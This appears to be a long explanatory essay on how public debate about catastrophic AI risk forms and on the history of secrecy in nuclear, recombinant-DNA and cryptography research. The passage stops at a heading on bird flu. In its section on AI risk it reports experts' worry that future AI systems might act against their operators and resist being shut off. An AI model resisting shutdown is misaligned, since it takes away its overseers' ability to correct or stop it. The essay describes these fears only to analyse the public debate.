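# How public debate about catastrophic AI risk forms, and which institutions sustain it

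## What is being debated, and how a risk becomes a public issue

The public debate about catastrophic AI risk is over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or even end the human species, and what anyone should do about it now. For years it belonged mostly to specialists. It reached governments and the general press in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and then a more capable model, GPT-4. Bengio (2023) recounts the sequence in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking for a temporary halt to the development of more powerful systems. Two months later, company heads and leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Yoshua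 Bengio signed both texts. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the extinction statement, and Yann LeCun, who then worked for Meta and publicly disagreed, so readers cannot settle the question by deferring to the most eminent scientists.

### The terms, and three claims under one name

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of a large pandemic or a nuclear war, whether or not humanity survives it. Superintelligence means a hypothetical AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Edward Geist, a nuclear strategist at the American policy research organisation RAND, has described how alignment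 can fail when a machine does what someone asked for but that person wanted, or should have asked for, something else.

Much of the disagreement depends on how people define existential risk. At a RAND panel, five experts said whether AI poses such a risk: two said yes, two said no, and Geist was unsure. Benjamin Boudreaux, who said yes, expects incremental harm to institutions and human agency rather than a sudden disaster. He would count a future without meaningful human activity as an unrecoverable loss even if nobody died. Jonathan Welburn, who said no, fears a concentration of wealth and power that could harm people for generations. Their forecasts are fairly similar, but they disagree about whether humanity could recover, which a yes-or-no poll would not show. Geist pointed out that even the hydrogen bomb is hard to classify, because today's arsenals probably could not kill everyone,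 but a country that wanted to build one that could might well be able to.

People also use "AI risk" for three claims. One is misuse, where a malicious person gets help from AI that was hard to get before. Jeff Alstott, the other panelist who said yes, gave the return of smallpox as his example. He said a biological weapon no longer takes much special equipment, so the remaining barrier is knowledge, which AI could supply.

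Another claim is that AI systems will act against the people who operate them. Broad and Metz (2026) summarise the reasoning in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* Companies give their systems more autonomy and connect them to the internet, and perhaps to power grids, stock markets and weapons, and the systems then cause unexpected trouble. Today a company can shut off a system that goes rogue, but some experts worry that later systems will resist being shut off.

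Another risk is gradual loss of human influence, in which people come to depend on AI, and on the firms that own it, until they no longer control their own institutions. Boudreaux worries about a risk of this kind. This loss requires no superintelligence and would not happen on any particular day.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A laboratory trial can show whether a novice gets further with a pathogen when a model helps, but not whether the model would shut down when ordered. Rebutting one claim can also leave another unanswered. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that he would worry about a virus escaping a laboratory rather than an AI escaping one. That answers the fear of runaway machines, but not Alstott's fear that AI helps somebody make the virus. Bengio defines the risk differently. His "rogue AIs"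 are powerful systems that carry out harmful goals whether or not a human intended the result, so they include a terrorist's obedient tool as well as a disobedient machine.

Past frequencies can't settle these questions, because no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. An airline analyst can count crashes, and NASA models asteroids well enough to put the risk this century of an impact that would endanger humanity at essentially zero. Any probability given for an AI catastrophe is a judgement based on arguments, analogies, tests and smaller incidents. Broad and Metz observe that many people in the AI industry held their dire beliefs before the technology had shown much power, which suggests to some critics that the belief is a habit. But if the danger were real, one would also hope for early warnings, so the timing seems weak evidence either way.

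### Who takes part

Researchers can explain how the systems work and where an argument fails, but they also have interests. Bengio mentions the commercial motives of industry and the psychological difficulty, which he says he shares, of accepting that one's own research might do severe harm. Both push towards reassurance, while other motives push towards alarm. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) cites a case study of nutrition in which scientists promoted a social problem partly to win political and material support for their work.

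The AI companies that develop the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, hold much of the direct evidence. They run the tests, usually see the incidents first, and decide how much to publish. Only officials can compel disclosure and make rules, but they can also classify what they learn. Campaigners keep a subject under discussion in months when nothing happens, and they are tempted to pick the version that moves people most. Journalists can question all the others in front of a large audience, within the space and time an editor allows. Citizens would bear the harm, and only they can say what risk they would accept for what benefit, but most have little time for the question and no means of checking a claim about a model.

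Hilgartner and Bosk call the people who present problems in public "operatives" because "activists" would not describe many of them. A television producer or public relations specialist, for example, may promote a problem because it is part of that day's work.

### How an issue gains and loses attention

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. During the 1968 presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and compared the answers with the news those voters were getting. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory* reports that the two were highly correlated. A correlation in one town doesn't show whether the news influenced the voters or editors followed their readers. The finding also concerns salience, which is how important people consider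 an issue relative to others, rather than what they believe about it. So heavy coverage of AI extinction should make people rank it higher among their concerns even if nobody changes their estimate of how likely it is. The effect should probably be stronger for AI extinction than for prices or crime, which people also experience outside the news.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe how later research turned from the prominence of issues to their attributes, which brought it close to the study of framing. Framing is presenting an issue so that certain causes, harms or remedies stand out. In an example that Hilgartner and Bosk borrow from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield, one can blame deaths from drunk driving on irresponsible drivers, flimsy cars, badly designed roads, a transport system that depends on cars, or the place of alcohol in adult social life.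 Choosing a different cause changes the remedy and who is held responsible.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for the frames people apply to AI. They combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 of them in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Three disputes ran through the material:

- whether engineers design a system's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as developers scale up computing resources;
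- whether an AI system is a passive tool or something like a mind;
- whether to slow development down or speed it up.

A person's position on the first two probably has a large effect on how the extinction claim sounds to them. Someone who sees AI as a passive tool finds the idea of it acting against its operators close to a contradiction, while someone who thinks AI develops abilities nobody designed sees this as an engineering problem.

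Framing theory suggests that early frames for a danger that hasn't happened will last, because no event corrects them. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, rejects the frame of the current discussion and complains to Broad and Metz that it dates from before the rise of deep learning, the neural-network method behind today's systems.

Hilgartner and Bosk start from the scarcity of public attention. Issues compete for it in public arenas, such as newspapers, legislatures and social media feeds. Every arena has a carrying capacity, measured in column space, minutes of airtime or hours of committee hearings. Individuals have one too, made up of the time, money and compassion they can spare. Rival definitions of a problem compete with each other, while the problem itself competes with all other problems. The attention a problem wins does not necessarily depend on how much harm it does.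 Hilgartner and Bosk ask why the indigenous peoples of Latin America, whole groups of whom were being killed, received less public attention than laboratory animals.

Hilgartner and Bosk also argue that an issue needs sustained drama to stay on the agenda, which puts a future danger at a disadvantage. Somebody has to create the drama, for example with an open letter, a resignation or an alarming test result, or borrow it from a real event. Climate scientists' warnings drew little public attention until the summer of 1988. The heat and drought that summer gave people something to connect the forecast to, though they weren't the catastrophe the scientists were forecasting. On this model, concern about AI can collapse because a war has taken its place on the agenda, even if the danger hasn't changed. Networks of operatives also work across several arenas at once, so a hearing, a newspaper series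 and a foundation report that look like independent signs of concern may come from the same few people.

The economist Downs had earlier proposed, in *Up and down with ecology* (1972), that public attention follows a regular sequence, the issue-attention cycle. His example was environmental concern in the United States. At first, experts recognise a problem while the public ignores it. A crisis then causes alarm and enthusiasm for a solution, but interest declines as people learn what a solution would cost. In the last stage, the issue remains in what Cahn, summarising the cycle, calls "a twilight realm", with occasional revivals. Hilgartner and Bosk object that a problem can be in several stages at once and that problems affect one another's development, which a single sequence leaves out.

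Downs relied on his own perception of the ecology issue. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the pattern in records, coding 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity fell after the peak, but not to its old level. In the areas where the comparison was possible, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. These counts measure government response and are weak evidence of results, because an organisation can exist and accomplish nothing.

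Still, the asymmetry matters for AI because, if attention is going to fall anyway, only the laws and agencies set up while it was high will remain. Peters and Hogwood noted that Downs never made clear whether people discover the costs before or after government acts, and they thought the order mattered a lot. If voters and companies come to resent the costs of slower AI development before any institution exists, the cycle could end with no law or agency in place.

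The last theory, the social amplification of risk, tries to explain why experts and the public so often react differently to the same hazard. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) describe information about a hazard passing through "stations", such as scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends, each of which strengthens some signals and weakens others. People's responses then have further consequences. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it devastated the plant's owner, brought stricter regulation and raised opposition to nuclear power. Weakening also occurs, as with indoor radon and smoking, which worried people less than the evidence warranted. Kasperson and colleagues don't use "amplification" to mean exaggeration. They reject the idea of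 a true risk that society distorts, and they think technical assessments leave out real consequences.

Public reaction to an event depends largely on what people think it signals about future harm. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance because everyone understands trains, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system suggests that worse is coming. Kasperson and colleagues list what people infer from such events. When officials resign "in conscience", the public infers that managers are hiding the risk, and when scientists dispute a study, it infers that the experts don't understand the hazard. Both examples apply to AI. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher quit the industry because he feared that humans would be unable to control the machines it was building, and Broad and Metz report that his resignation made headlines around the world. It is good evidence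 that his fear was sincere, but much weaker evidence that the fear was correct. Kasperson and colleagues expect disputes among scientists to raise concern wherever people already fear the hazard, so a scientist who publicly argues that talk of extinction is overblown may make people more worried about it.

*Social amplification of risk*, a study of 128 hazard events, found that social processes substantially shaped the events' social and economic impacts, but also that amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of the risks. So public reaction is not arbitrary, at least for hazards that have already produced events. Nobody can check this for extinction, which has not happened. Retelling, at least, can amplify a risk without an accident: Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite an experiment in which people passed a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it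 described grew as they retold it.

Kasperson and colleagues repeat the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. This can be true even if Downs is right that the public loses interest, because people can keep believing in a danger after they stop thinking about it.

### Three tests of a debate

These theories are about attention, which bad arguments can also attract. To judge the quality of a debate about a danger that has not happened yet, it helps to ask who can speak, what evidence outsiders can check, and whether the debate can change a decision.

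Public debate fails most obviously when people who know something risk their jobs by saying it. It also fails, less visibly, when the people who would be harmed never get to speak. Some exclusion is unavoidable because every arena has limited room, so what matters is who decides whom to exclude and on what grounds.

If a company publishes a test result and no outsider can repeat the test or see the data, readers have only the company's reputation to go on, whether the result is reassuring or alarming. Boudreaux called for audits at the RAND panel for this reason, arguing that companies extol the benefits of AI and so should show the data. Some secrecy is defensible, because a full account of how a model helps people work with a pathogen would itself help them do so. US law keeps nuclear weapons information secret out of a similar worry. In such cases, readers can judge a claim by whether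 anyone independent has seen the evidence withheld from the public.

A debate can change a decision only if someone with the power to launch, delay, fund or forbid something would act differently depending on how the argument turns out. That doesn't require agreement about extinction. Nidhi Kalra, the second of the RAND panelists who answered no on existential risk, suggested asking what one would have to believe to prefer one action over another, how much evidence that belief would take, and what the trade-offs are if it turns out to be wrong. When the moderator asked for policies that both sides might accept, she proposed not moving too quickly to build AI into critical infrastructure. People who fear that AI will escape control also include building it into critical infrastructure among the steps in their account of how that would happen.

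## How openly nuclear weapons and other hazardous research were debated

Physicists argued about whether to keep their work on nuclear fission secret before any government asked them to. In *Restricted Data* (2024, first published in 2021), a history of American nuclear secrecy, Alex Wellerstein describes that secrecy as foreign to American science, nearly unprecedented, and disputed from the start. Biologists and cryptographers later faced similar choices and settled them differently.

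### Physicists try to censor themselves

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who left Germany in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that autumn while crossing a London street. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) explains that he patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty, because Britain kept a patent secret only if the government owned it. He knew of no element then that would sustain the reaction. In January 1939 he heard that uranium nuclei split when they absorb a neutron, and he guessed that the splitting releases more neutrons. He wanted to keep that from Germany, so he approached the two physicists most likely to have the same idea, Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

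Fermi replied "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. Isidor Rabi, his colleague at Columbia University, answered that ten percent isn't remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both meant to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

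By March both Fermi and Szilard had found the neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to keep the results secret, and Fermi gave way to the majority. Then Joliot's group published. Szilard still wanted to withhold the papers. He reasoned that the Americans could read Joliot's results but Joliot could not read theirs, so Joliot would eventually have to join them in withholding results. Fermi thought this made no sense, and George Pegram, who headed the department, decided to publish. According to Szilard, Pegram relied on a mistake. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew the results and concluded that they had spread, but Szilard himself had told the physicist, under a pledge of secrecy.

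One laboratory in Paris had broken the scheme. The scheme revived in 1940, when Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which anyone planning a reactor would want to know. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. German physicists misjudged graphite and turned to heavy water, though historians disagree about how much that delayed them. According to *Scientists with a secret* in Physics Today, the physicists' self-censorship took more than a year from the first attempt to become fairly complete. Bernstein writes in *Secrets* that the discoverers of plutonium later sent the *Physical Review* two letters, and the details stayed out of print until after the war.

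Szilard also used the threat of publication. In February 1940, after months of silence from Washington, he submitted a paper on uranium and graphite and asked the editor to delay it. Albert Einstein then wrote a letter warning that the paper would appear unless someone held it up. An intermediary passed the letter to President Roosevelt, who asked for another meeting of his uranium committee.

Until then, a handful of physicists, a head of department and a journal editor had decided what to publish, and nobody else knew there was a decision to contest. The government soon replaced their arrangement with compartmentalisation, under which workers learned only what their jobs required. Harold Urey, who was studying how to separate the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, had orders not to discuss producing it in quantity with Szilard or Fermi. Szilard, who became a critic of compartmentalisation,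 believed this restriction was why no American physicist could tell the government that such a bomb was feasible until British colleagues, who talked to one another more freely, pointed it out.

### A risk of extinction assessed in secret

In 1942 Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might start a nuclear fusion reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that he took the worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division. They decided it could not happen. The best-known statement of the reasoning is Los Alamos report LA-602, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which dates from August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943 but never published it.

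A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. LA-602 compares the two rates and deliberately overstates the gain. It assumes that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide with enough energy, that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all this energy stays where it is released. For the loss, it counts the energy that hot electrons radiate away, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The calculated loss is larger than the gain at every temperature. The margin shrinks as the temperature rises, to less than a factor of three in the hottest cases, but heating enough air that far would require completely burning well over a thousand tonnes of fissile material. LA-602 still ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and its experimental basis poor.

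The Manhattan Project physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, as hundreds of later open-air tests confirmed. But before the first test in July 1945, only colleagues on the same project, who wanted it to succeed, could check their work for errors. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, raised a similar question in March 1946, before an underwater test in the Pacific. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but to him, as an outsider, the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked weak. He worried mainly that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

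Bethe answered the fear in public that same month, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but a figure with no published calculation behind it still reached the public. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, after interviewing the physicist Arthur Compton, wrote that the scientists had been prepared to stop if the chance of destroying the earth exceeded about three in a million. Bethe later denied there had ever been such a probability. The fear returned in the *Bulletin* in 1975, and four years later two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a fuller analysis, which any physicist could check. They calculated that setting off the oceans would require about twenty times more deuterium than the water contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

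Los Alamos also privately studied a global hazard besides the atmosphere question. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air. The laboratory's copy carries an unclassified marking from reviews in 2024.

### Scientists object, and the Army stamps the objection secret

By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard wanted to know what purpose the bomb now served. Because of secrecy, he could lawfully ask hardly anyone except the president, and Roosevelt died before Szilard's memorandum reached him. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes told him that, according to General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, there was no uranium in Russia. Szilard replied that such a large country very likely had low-grade ore.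 Any geologist could have confirmed this, but Byrnes could not ask geologists openly.

On 1 June 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on the atomic bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017). Ten days later, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory objected in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group of citizens aware of a grave danger of which the rest of mankind knew nothing. They proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island before any use in war.

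They also argued that secrecy could not protect the country for long. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace American steps within a few years, and in peacetime the project's own staff would scatter to universities and keep working on related problems. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, which fits the forecast well, but spying had shortened the work, so the date doesn't prove that independent research would have been as quick.

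The typescript of the Franck Report was stamped "Secret", and the copy in the National Archives is number two of six. A panel of four physicists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The public saw none of this exchange. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, asked the Army to release it in January 1946, and a version appeared in the *Bulletin* that May. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) compares that version with the original. The censors changed "million" to "thousand" in a comparison of the bomb's destructive power with a rocket's, probably because the larger number hinted at a hydrogen bomb. They also cut passages with no technical content, including one that said the way America first revealed the weapon might be of fateful importance. They inked over another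 sentence so heavily that Wellerstein deciphered it only in 2014. It expressed the fear that early unannounced use would make other nations see the United States as something like "a nascent Germany".

Szilard, meanwhile, had drafted a petition on moral grounds. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), opens with "Discoveries of which the people of the United States are not aware". It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and refused them. Seventy people signed. Compartmentalisation limited how many could, because many project workers, according to the Nuclear Museum, did not know they were making a bomb. Compton passed the petition to the Army on 24 July. Groves held it until 1 August, then sent it to the War Department while Truman was abroad. The Interim Committee's secretary wrote the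 following year that sending it on would have served "no useful purpose", because the proper authorities had already settled the question.

After Hiroshima, Szilard declassified the petition with the Army's consent and told the White House he planned to publish it. Groves had it reclassified. The reason, given in a letter also stamped "Secret," was that readers might conclude there had been dissension within the project. Szilard noticed that the Army's definition of "secret" covered information harmful to the prestige of a government activity, which was not what Congress had meant when it passed the Espionage Act. The editors of his memoirs date the petition's final release to July 1957. His covering letter was stamped declassified in November 1961.

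Groves had also been collecting material against Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter he wrote that day, while the petition was circulating, to Winston Churchill's science adviser about an earlier meeting with Szilard. Somebody later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used these lists to retaliate. This is plausible, but the lists alone do not show how they were used.

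### What the government chose to tell

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published a technical history of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Truman approved the release despite British reluctance and objections that it would help the Soviet Union. Its supporters wanted it for different reasons. Smyth wrote in his introduction that "ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens". Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) sets that sentence beside Groves's foreword. Around 500,000 people had worked on the bomb, and Groves feared that the secret would leak without a clear rule, so they could talk about anything in the book and nothing else. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had the further aim of using the report to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists", according to a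 passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008).

*The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017) explains that Smyth's account of the atomic bomb project could include a fact if people already knew it, if it was fairly obvious, or if it had no real bearing on making bombs. Basic physics met these rules most easily, while much of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering was left out. Smyth was also a physicist, inclined to see his own field's contributions as the most important, and Wellerstein thinks this bias mattered more than others have allowed. Readers could finish the report believing they knew how a bomb was made, even though they had learned little that would help them build one.

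That was still enough to begin an informed argument about international control, but it was much less useful for judging what the bomb did to people. Groves and his staff had not expected radiation sickness to matter among survivors, because they thought blast and fire would kill anyone close enough to get it. When Japanese reports of radiation deaths appeared in August, Groves tried to deny and suppress them.

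The next fight was over the War Department's draft bill on atomic energy, known as the May-Johnson bill. An Army colonel asked the Chicago physicists to stay quiet until Congress took it up, and promised that they could all have their say then. The House committee held one day of hearings, and only supporters spoke. Szilard then learned from Compton that the Army had wanted the physicists silent so that the bill could pass without unnecessary discussion. He told two newspapers, one of which ran the story without naming its source. He and the physicist Edward Condon lobbied Congress and the Cabinet, and scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge organised against the bill. Scientists at Los Alamos, influenced by Oppenheimer, supported it. The committee reopened its hearings for a second day, and the bill eventually failed.

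The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission, as the protesting scientists wanted. Early drafts had leaned towards sharing research, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada hardened Congress while it was considering them. The Act also created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use in generating power. In most other areas information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data was secret from the moment it existed until the Atomic Energy Commission released it. In principle, a private citizen could therefore have an idea that he had no right to publish. AI has no such legal category, and its developers largely decide for themselves what to withhold.

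The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* sets out Wellerstein's view that nuclear secrecy does little to stop the spread of weapons and has stifled debate about them. Defenders of secrecy can reply that engineering details take years to work out, and that even a few years' delay was worthwhile. But Wellerstein notes that Groves himself relied more on cornering the supply of ore than on secrecy. The two sides disagree mainly about what rivals lack, because hiding technical knowledge does little to stop a rival whose main obstacle is building the factories.

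### A public argument around the secret

The campaign produced lasting institutions. Local groups of scientists formed the Federation of American Scientists in the winter of 1945, with an office in Washington, and Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December. In 1947 the *Bulletin* put a clock on its cover, set at seven minutes to midnight. Scientists in these groups could speak freely about treaties and war, but those with security clearances could not publish everything they knew.

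The United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb with little informed public debate. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, secretly recommended against an all-out effort to build it. A majority wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and Fermi and Rabi, in a separate statement, called it an evil thing in any light. The advisers also wanted the government to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. In November a senator accidentally revealed the project on television, but the public still didn't know what the advisers had recommended when Truman announced in January 1950 that work would go ahead. When Bethe wrote about the weapon for *Scientific American* that spring, the Commission had the printed copies of the issue burned, and the magazine cut parts of his article. The public learned of the advisers'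 opposition in 1954, from the published transcript of the hearing that led to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance. The advisers' report was published in the 1970s.

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. The bomb released 15 megatons, about two and a half times the predicted yield, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the boat must have been inside the zone. Japanese scientists analysed the ash on its deck. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime bomb project, used their results to work out that most of the explosion's energy came from fission of ordinary uranium, which explained why it produced so much fallout.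 Ralph Lapp, who had signed the 1945 petition, told *Bulletin* readers how far lethal fallout could travel. The Commission published its own account in February 1955, eleven months after the test, and acknowledged that some 7,000 square miles had been dangerously contaminated.

Outsiders succeeded in the debate over fallout because fallout left evidence that no one could classify. Anyone with a Geiger counter and a sample could contest an official statement about exposure. Outsiders could not check the arguments for or against building the hydrogen bomb, because those were secret.

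In July 1955, Rotblat chaired the press conference at which Bertrand Russell presented the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Russell had drafted it, and Einstein had signed it shortly before his death that April. Its eleven signers included Joliot, who had rejected Szilard's call for silence in 1939, and Bridgman, who had worried about what a nuclear explosion might do to the sea. They wrote that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. To answer the suspicion that such warnings were political, they reported that "the men who know most are the most gloomy". Readers had to take this largely on trust because, although the signers cited the Bikini test, nobody had yet published a model of what a full nuclear war would do to the planet.

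The Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for scientists to meet, and in July 1957 twenty-two of them, from both sides of the Cold War, gathered in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The Pugwash conferences that followed were private, and participants spoke only for themselves. Because the talks were private, Soviet and American scientists could say things they could not say in public, but it is also hard to tell how much the talks influenced later treaties.

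In St. Louis, doctors, scientists and local women's groups began collecting children's milk teeth in December 1958 to measure strontium-90, a fission product that the body stores in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. Families gave about 320,000 teeth over the following decade. The first results, which Louise Reiss published in *Science* in 1961, showed the level rising in children born in the early 1950s as testing grew. The survey gave parents a figure for their own city's children, but it measured exposure and not illness, so scientists went on disputing how many cancers fallout would cause. The treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet tests in the open air. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis also helped bring it about, so nobody can say how much the survey contributed.

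The Restricted Data category faced its most serious court challenge in 1979. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb works from public documents, interviews and government-approved visits to weapons plants. He thought secrecy kept citizens out of decisions about nuclear weapons, and he wanted to show that anyone could discover the secret. When his magazine, *The Progressive*, was about to print the article, the government went to court and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe the right to publish, but wrongly allowing the article could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Some of the government's evidence was secret, so the editors could not read the full case against them. The government dropped the case that September after a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing similar information,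 and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, in Physics Today, raises two questions about the case that are still hard to answer: was the design still a secret if Morland could find it, and did the government reveal it by trying to suppress it? No higher court ruled on whether the state can own an idea that a citizen works out alone. Warren's comparison of the two possible mistakes would justify suppressing almost anything if the imagined harm is large enough and nobody has to estimate how likely publication is to cause it.

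In 1983 the argument about extinction finally centred on a public calculation. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan modelled the smoke from burning cities and forests and estimated that temperatures on land could fall to between −15°C and −25°C after a large war. Sagan described this "nuclear winter" in the newspaper supplement *Parade* on 30 October, almost two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Critics called that propaganda ahead of peer review, but Sagan thought the danger was too grave to wait. The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to hold heat. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider added oceans and winds and reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that the cooling would be much milder, which made extinction very unlikely. Later climate models have again found severe and lasting cooling, and much now depends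 on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. The estimate changed because people outside the original group could rerun the calculation, which was not possible with the wartime one.

### Recombinant DNA: publish everything, restrict the experiments

When biologists learned in the early 1970s to join DNA from different species, some feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated hazard. They would do the riskiest experiments only in sealed laboratories or not at all. Sixteen journalists attended, on condition that they reported nothing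 until the meeting ended. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded.

Nobody proposed hiding results, so outsiders could dispute both the science and the precautions, but they could not set the agenda at Asilomar. The organisers left aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and nearly everyone who voted had a professional interest in resuming the work. Opponents found another forum in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory. The city council held televised hearings in 1976, obtained a pause, and appointed a panel of residents with no stake in the research. After months of testimony, the panel recommended letting the work proceed with extra safeguards, and the council made that recommendation law in 1977. The federal government loosened its rules as experience accumulated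 without the feared accidents. This fits the view of biologists who thought the original alarm exaggerated, but it does not show that precautions were pointless when the risks were still unknown.

### Cryptography: an agency without a statute

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a near-monopoly on advanced code-making until the 1970s. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing privately, warned the engineers' professional institute that presenting such work at international meetings might break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers thought students faced more legal risk than a professor, so Hellman presented his students' papers himself. In 1978 the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications for encryption devices,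 one from a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew both after protests.

The agency's director, Bobby Inman, argued publicly that unrestricted publication would make it harder to intercept foreign messages and protect American ones. He suggested that the government might need the kind of authority over cryptography that it had over atomic energy. The researchers answered that banks and private citizens needed good codes too, and that a code deserves trust only after outsiders have tried to break it. In 1981, a committee including both sides settled on voluntary review, in which authors could send papers to the agency before publication and could ignore its advice. George Davida, the Wisconsin professor, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would inhibit research.

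A National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, took up the wider question. Its 1982 report found that open university research accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. The panel thought the United States would be safer staying ahead than hiding its science. It would allow limited controls only where a field was moving quickly towards applications, the military use was direct, the Soviet Union would benefit soon, and no other country was likely to reveal the information. The fission work of 1939 would not have met the last condition, because Joliot was free to publish.

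President Reagan adopted much of this reasoning in directive NSDD-189 in September 1985. Fundamental research would stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government would have to classify any work that national security required it to control. The directive made an exception for existing statutes, so the rules on Restricted Data did not change. Researchers could still decide whether to publish, and other cryptographers could try to break what they published. The National Security Agency could not show them the intelligence losses it feared without revealing its methods, so its case was the hardest for outsiders to examine. Its British counterpart had invented much the same public-key technique in the early 1970s but kept it secret until 1997, when the openly published version was already protecting commerce on the internet.

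### Bird flu: advice to remove the methods

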